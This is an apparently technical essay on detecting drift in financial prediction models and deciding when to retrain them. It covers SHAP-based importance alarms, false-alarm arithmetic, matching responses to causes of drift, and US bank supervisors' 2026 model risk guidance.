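Alam and colleagues compare detectors but report no run without the SHAP step, so their results don't measure what SHAP contributed. None of the four detectors uses SHAP values, and the published formula for choosing which models to retrain ranks them by how much their errors have grown. By that formula, the system would retrain the same models without SHAP. They also treat a large increase in a feature's average SHAP value as a cause of error, but their SHAP formula divides the prediction among the features, not the error.

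The reported return on investment of up to 417 times the cost applies to the whole system and relies on a model of inventory costs. The paper's figures of $3.7 million saved for $9,600 of computing imply a return of about 384 times the cost.

An error alarm can also show which features are involved, as *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) does by testing for changes in a model's error. The strongest remaining argument for an importance alarm is therefore that it might give a warning before outcomes arrive, when error can't yet be measured. These retraining experiments do not test this with financial data.

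### How often an alarm is right

Suppose harmful shifts occur in 2% of months, and an importance alarm detects 80% of them but also sounds in 10% of the other months. Out of 1,000 months, 20 bring a harmful shift and the alarm catches 16. It also sounds in 98 of the 980 harmless months. The probability that an alarm is right is then

16 / (16 + 98) = 14%

Whether to retrain on a 14% chance depends on the costs. Katz gives the standard rule, which is to retrain if

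P(harmful shift) > cost of needless retraining / (cost of needless retraining + cost of waiting)

If there is a 14% chance that the model is stale, retraining is worthwhile only when the loss from keeping a stale model is more than about six times the cost of a needless retraining. That may well be true for a lender whose stale model would approve thousands of bad loans. A more modest response, such as checking the data, is worthwhile for a much smaller benefit.

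Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more shifts. Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 14% to only 17%, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 62%. A null band with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate would raise it to 25%, but only if every real change in importance were harmful, and many are not. In a fraud dataset that Dasari considered for the study, 190 of 428 features had shifted significantly, with no consistent loss of accuracy.

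Pure concept shift makes an importance alarm less reliable, because an alarm on a frozen model detects it only by chance, here 10% of the time. If half of the harmful shifts are pure concept shifts, the alarm detects 45% of harmful shifts instead of 80%, and 8% of its alarms are correct.

An analyst could wait for a second signal before retraining. Suppose a check of recent errors confirms 60% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. About 10 true and 10 false alarms would remain, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be right. Waiting would delay retraining, and the two-step process would catch only 48% of harmful shifts. The calculation assumes that the two signals' errors are independent, but in a turbulent month the same jump in volatility may trigger both.

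Published success rates need the same adjustment. Of the alarms raised by Kwak and colleagues' learned method, 71% came during periods of rising error, but so did 48% of those set by a plain schedule, because errors rose so often. If errors rose in only 2% of periods, an alarm equally able to tell good periods from bad would be right only about 5% of the time.

### Matching the response to the cause

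Retraining is only one possible response to an alarm, and for some causes it is the wrong one.

| Likely cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | One feature changes abruptly for every stock | Repair the feed and keep the model |
| Covariate shift | Errors grow only at unfamiliar feature values | Reweight the training data or make no forecast |
| Changed overall level | Ranking still works but probabilities are too low or high | Recalibrate |
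| Concept shift | Errors grow at familiar feature values | Retrain on newer data with a shorter window |
| Brief shock | Sudden losses and high volatility | Reduce positions and wait |

Attributions are most useful for the first row. Suppose a supplier starts reporting momentum as a decimal, so that 18% arrives as 0.18 instead of 18. In the two-feature model, momentum's SHAP values, which had ranged from −0.40 to +0.40 across the four stocks, all become about −0.16. An input monitor would catch this too, but the SHAP values also show how much the fault changes each forecast.

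Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe adapting to corrupted data as "an error rather than a repair". They built a system that can retrain, alert a person or return to an earlier model. It tests each retrained model on part of the data before fully deploying it. On a stream with subtle corruption, the system performed worse than simple alarm-triggered retraining in all 30 runs. When retraining required few resources, removing the trial stage improved results on 11 of 13 streams, because the trials had rejected many models that would have helped.

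The full system beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no retraining) on only four streams, and only when one retraining was counted as equal to a number of prediction errors within a certain range. On one of these streams, that range was 146 to 1,706 errors. Choosing a response according to the cause of the problem is sensible, but an automatic system for doing so can be a greater burden than the mistakes it prevents.

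Reweighting for covariate shift works only if some past observations resemble current ones. If none do, as when the yield-curve slope falls far below its historical range, declining to forecast is safer. If the model still works at the new input values, it needs no change.

Recalibration is a low-effort response when a recession doubles the default rate but the model still ranks borrowers correctly. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends testing whether a changed default rate explains the errors before fully retraining the model.

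Concept shift calls for retraining, but only once there are enough new data. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough data have accumulated since the change. ATOMS handles the same problem by choosing its training window each month.

A brief shock is the hardest case, because retraining on crisis data can make the model less accurate during the recovery. Suppose momentum's true coefficient falls from 0.02 to −0.04 for two months and then returns to 0.02, and the model is refitted every month on the last 12 months. Ignoring estimation noise and assuming constant feature variance, the fitted coefficient is 0.01 for the eleven months after the crisis, half its correct value. Compared with leaving the model alone, retraining removes 8% of the extra squared error during the crisis but adds about twice that amount afterwards.

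If the reversal lasts nine months instead, retraining saves more than it later costs. The analyst doesn't know at the start how long the reversal will last. Halving the positions halves the losses in either case, but it also halves the gains if the model turns out to be right. It also leaves the model ready for a recovery.

### What bank supervisors ask for

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the US Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers traditional statistical models and AI models other than generative and agentic AI.

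Under this guidance, ongoing monitoring means evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. If it does not, the bank may need to adjust the model's output (an overlay), adjust the model itself or redevelop it. The guidance also describes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. It sets no retraining schedule, and the frequency of monitoring reports depends on the model's importance to the bank and the availability of new data.

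The guidance mentions interpretability measures only as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, not as part of ongoing monitoring. A bank may track feature importance, but the guidance doesn't recommend it. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.
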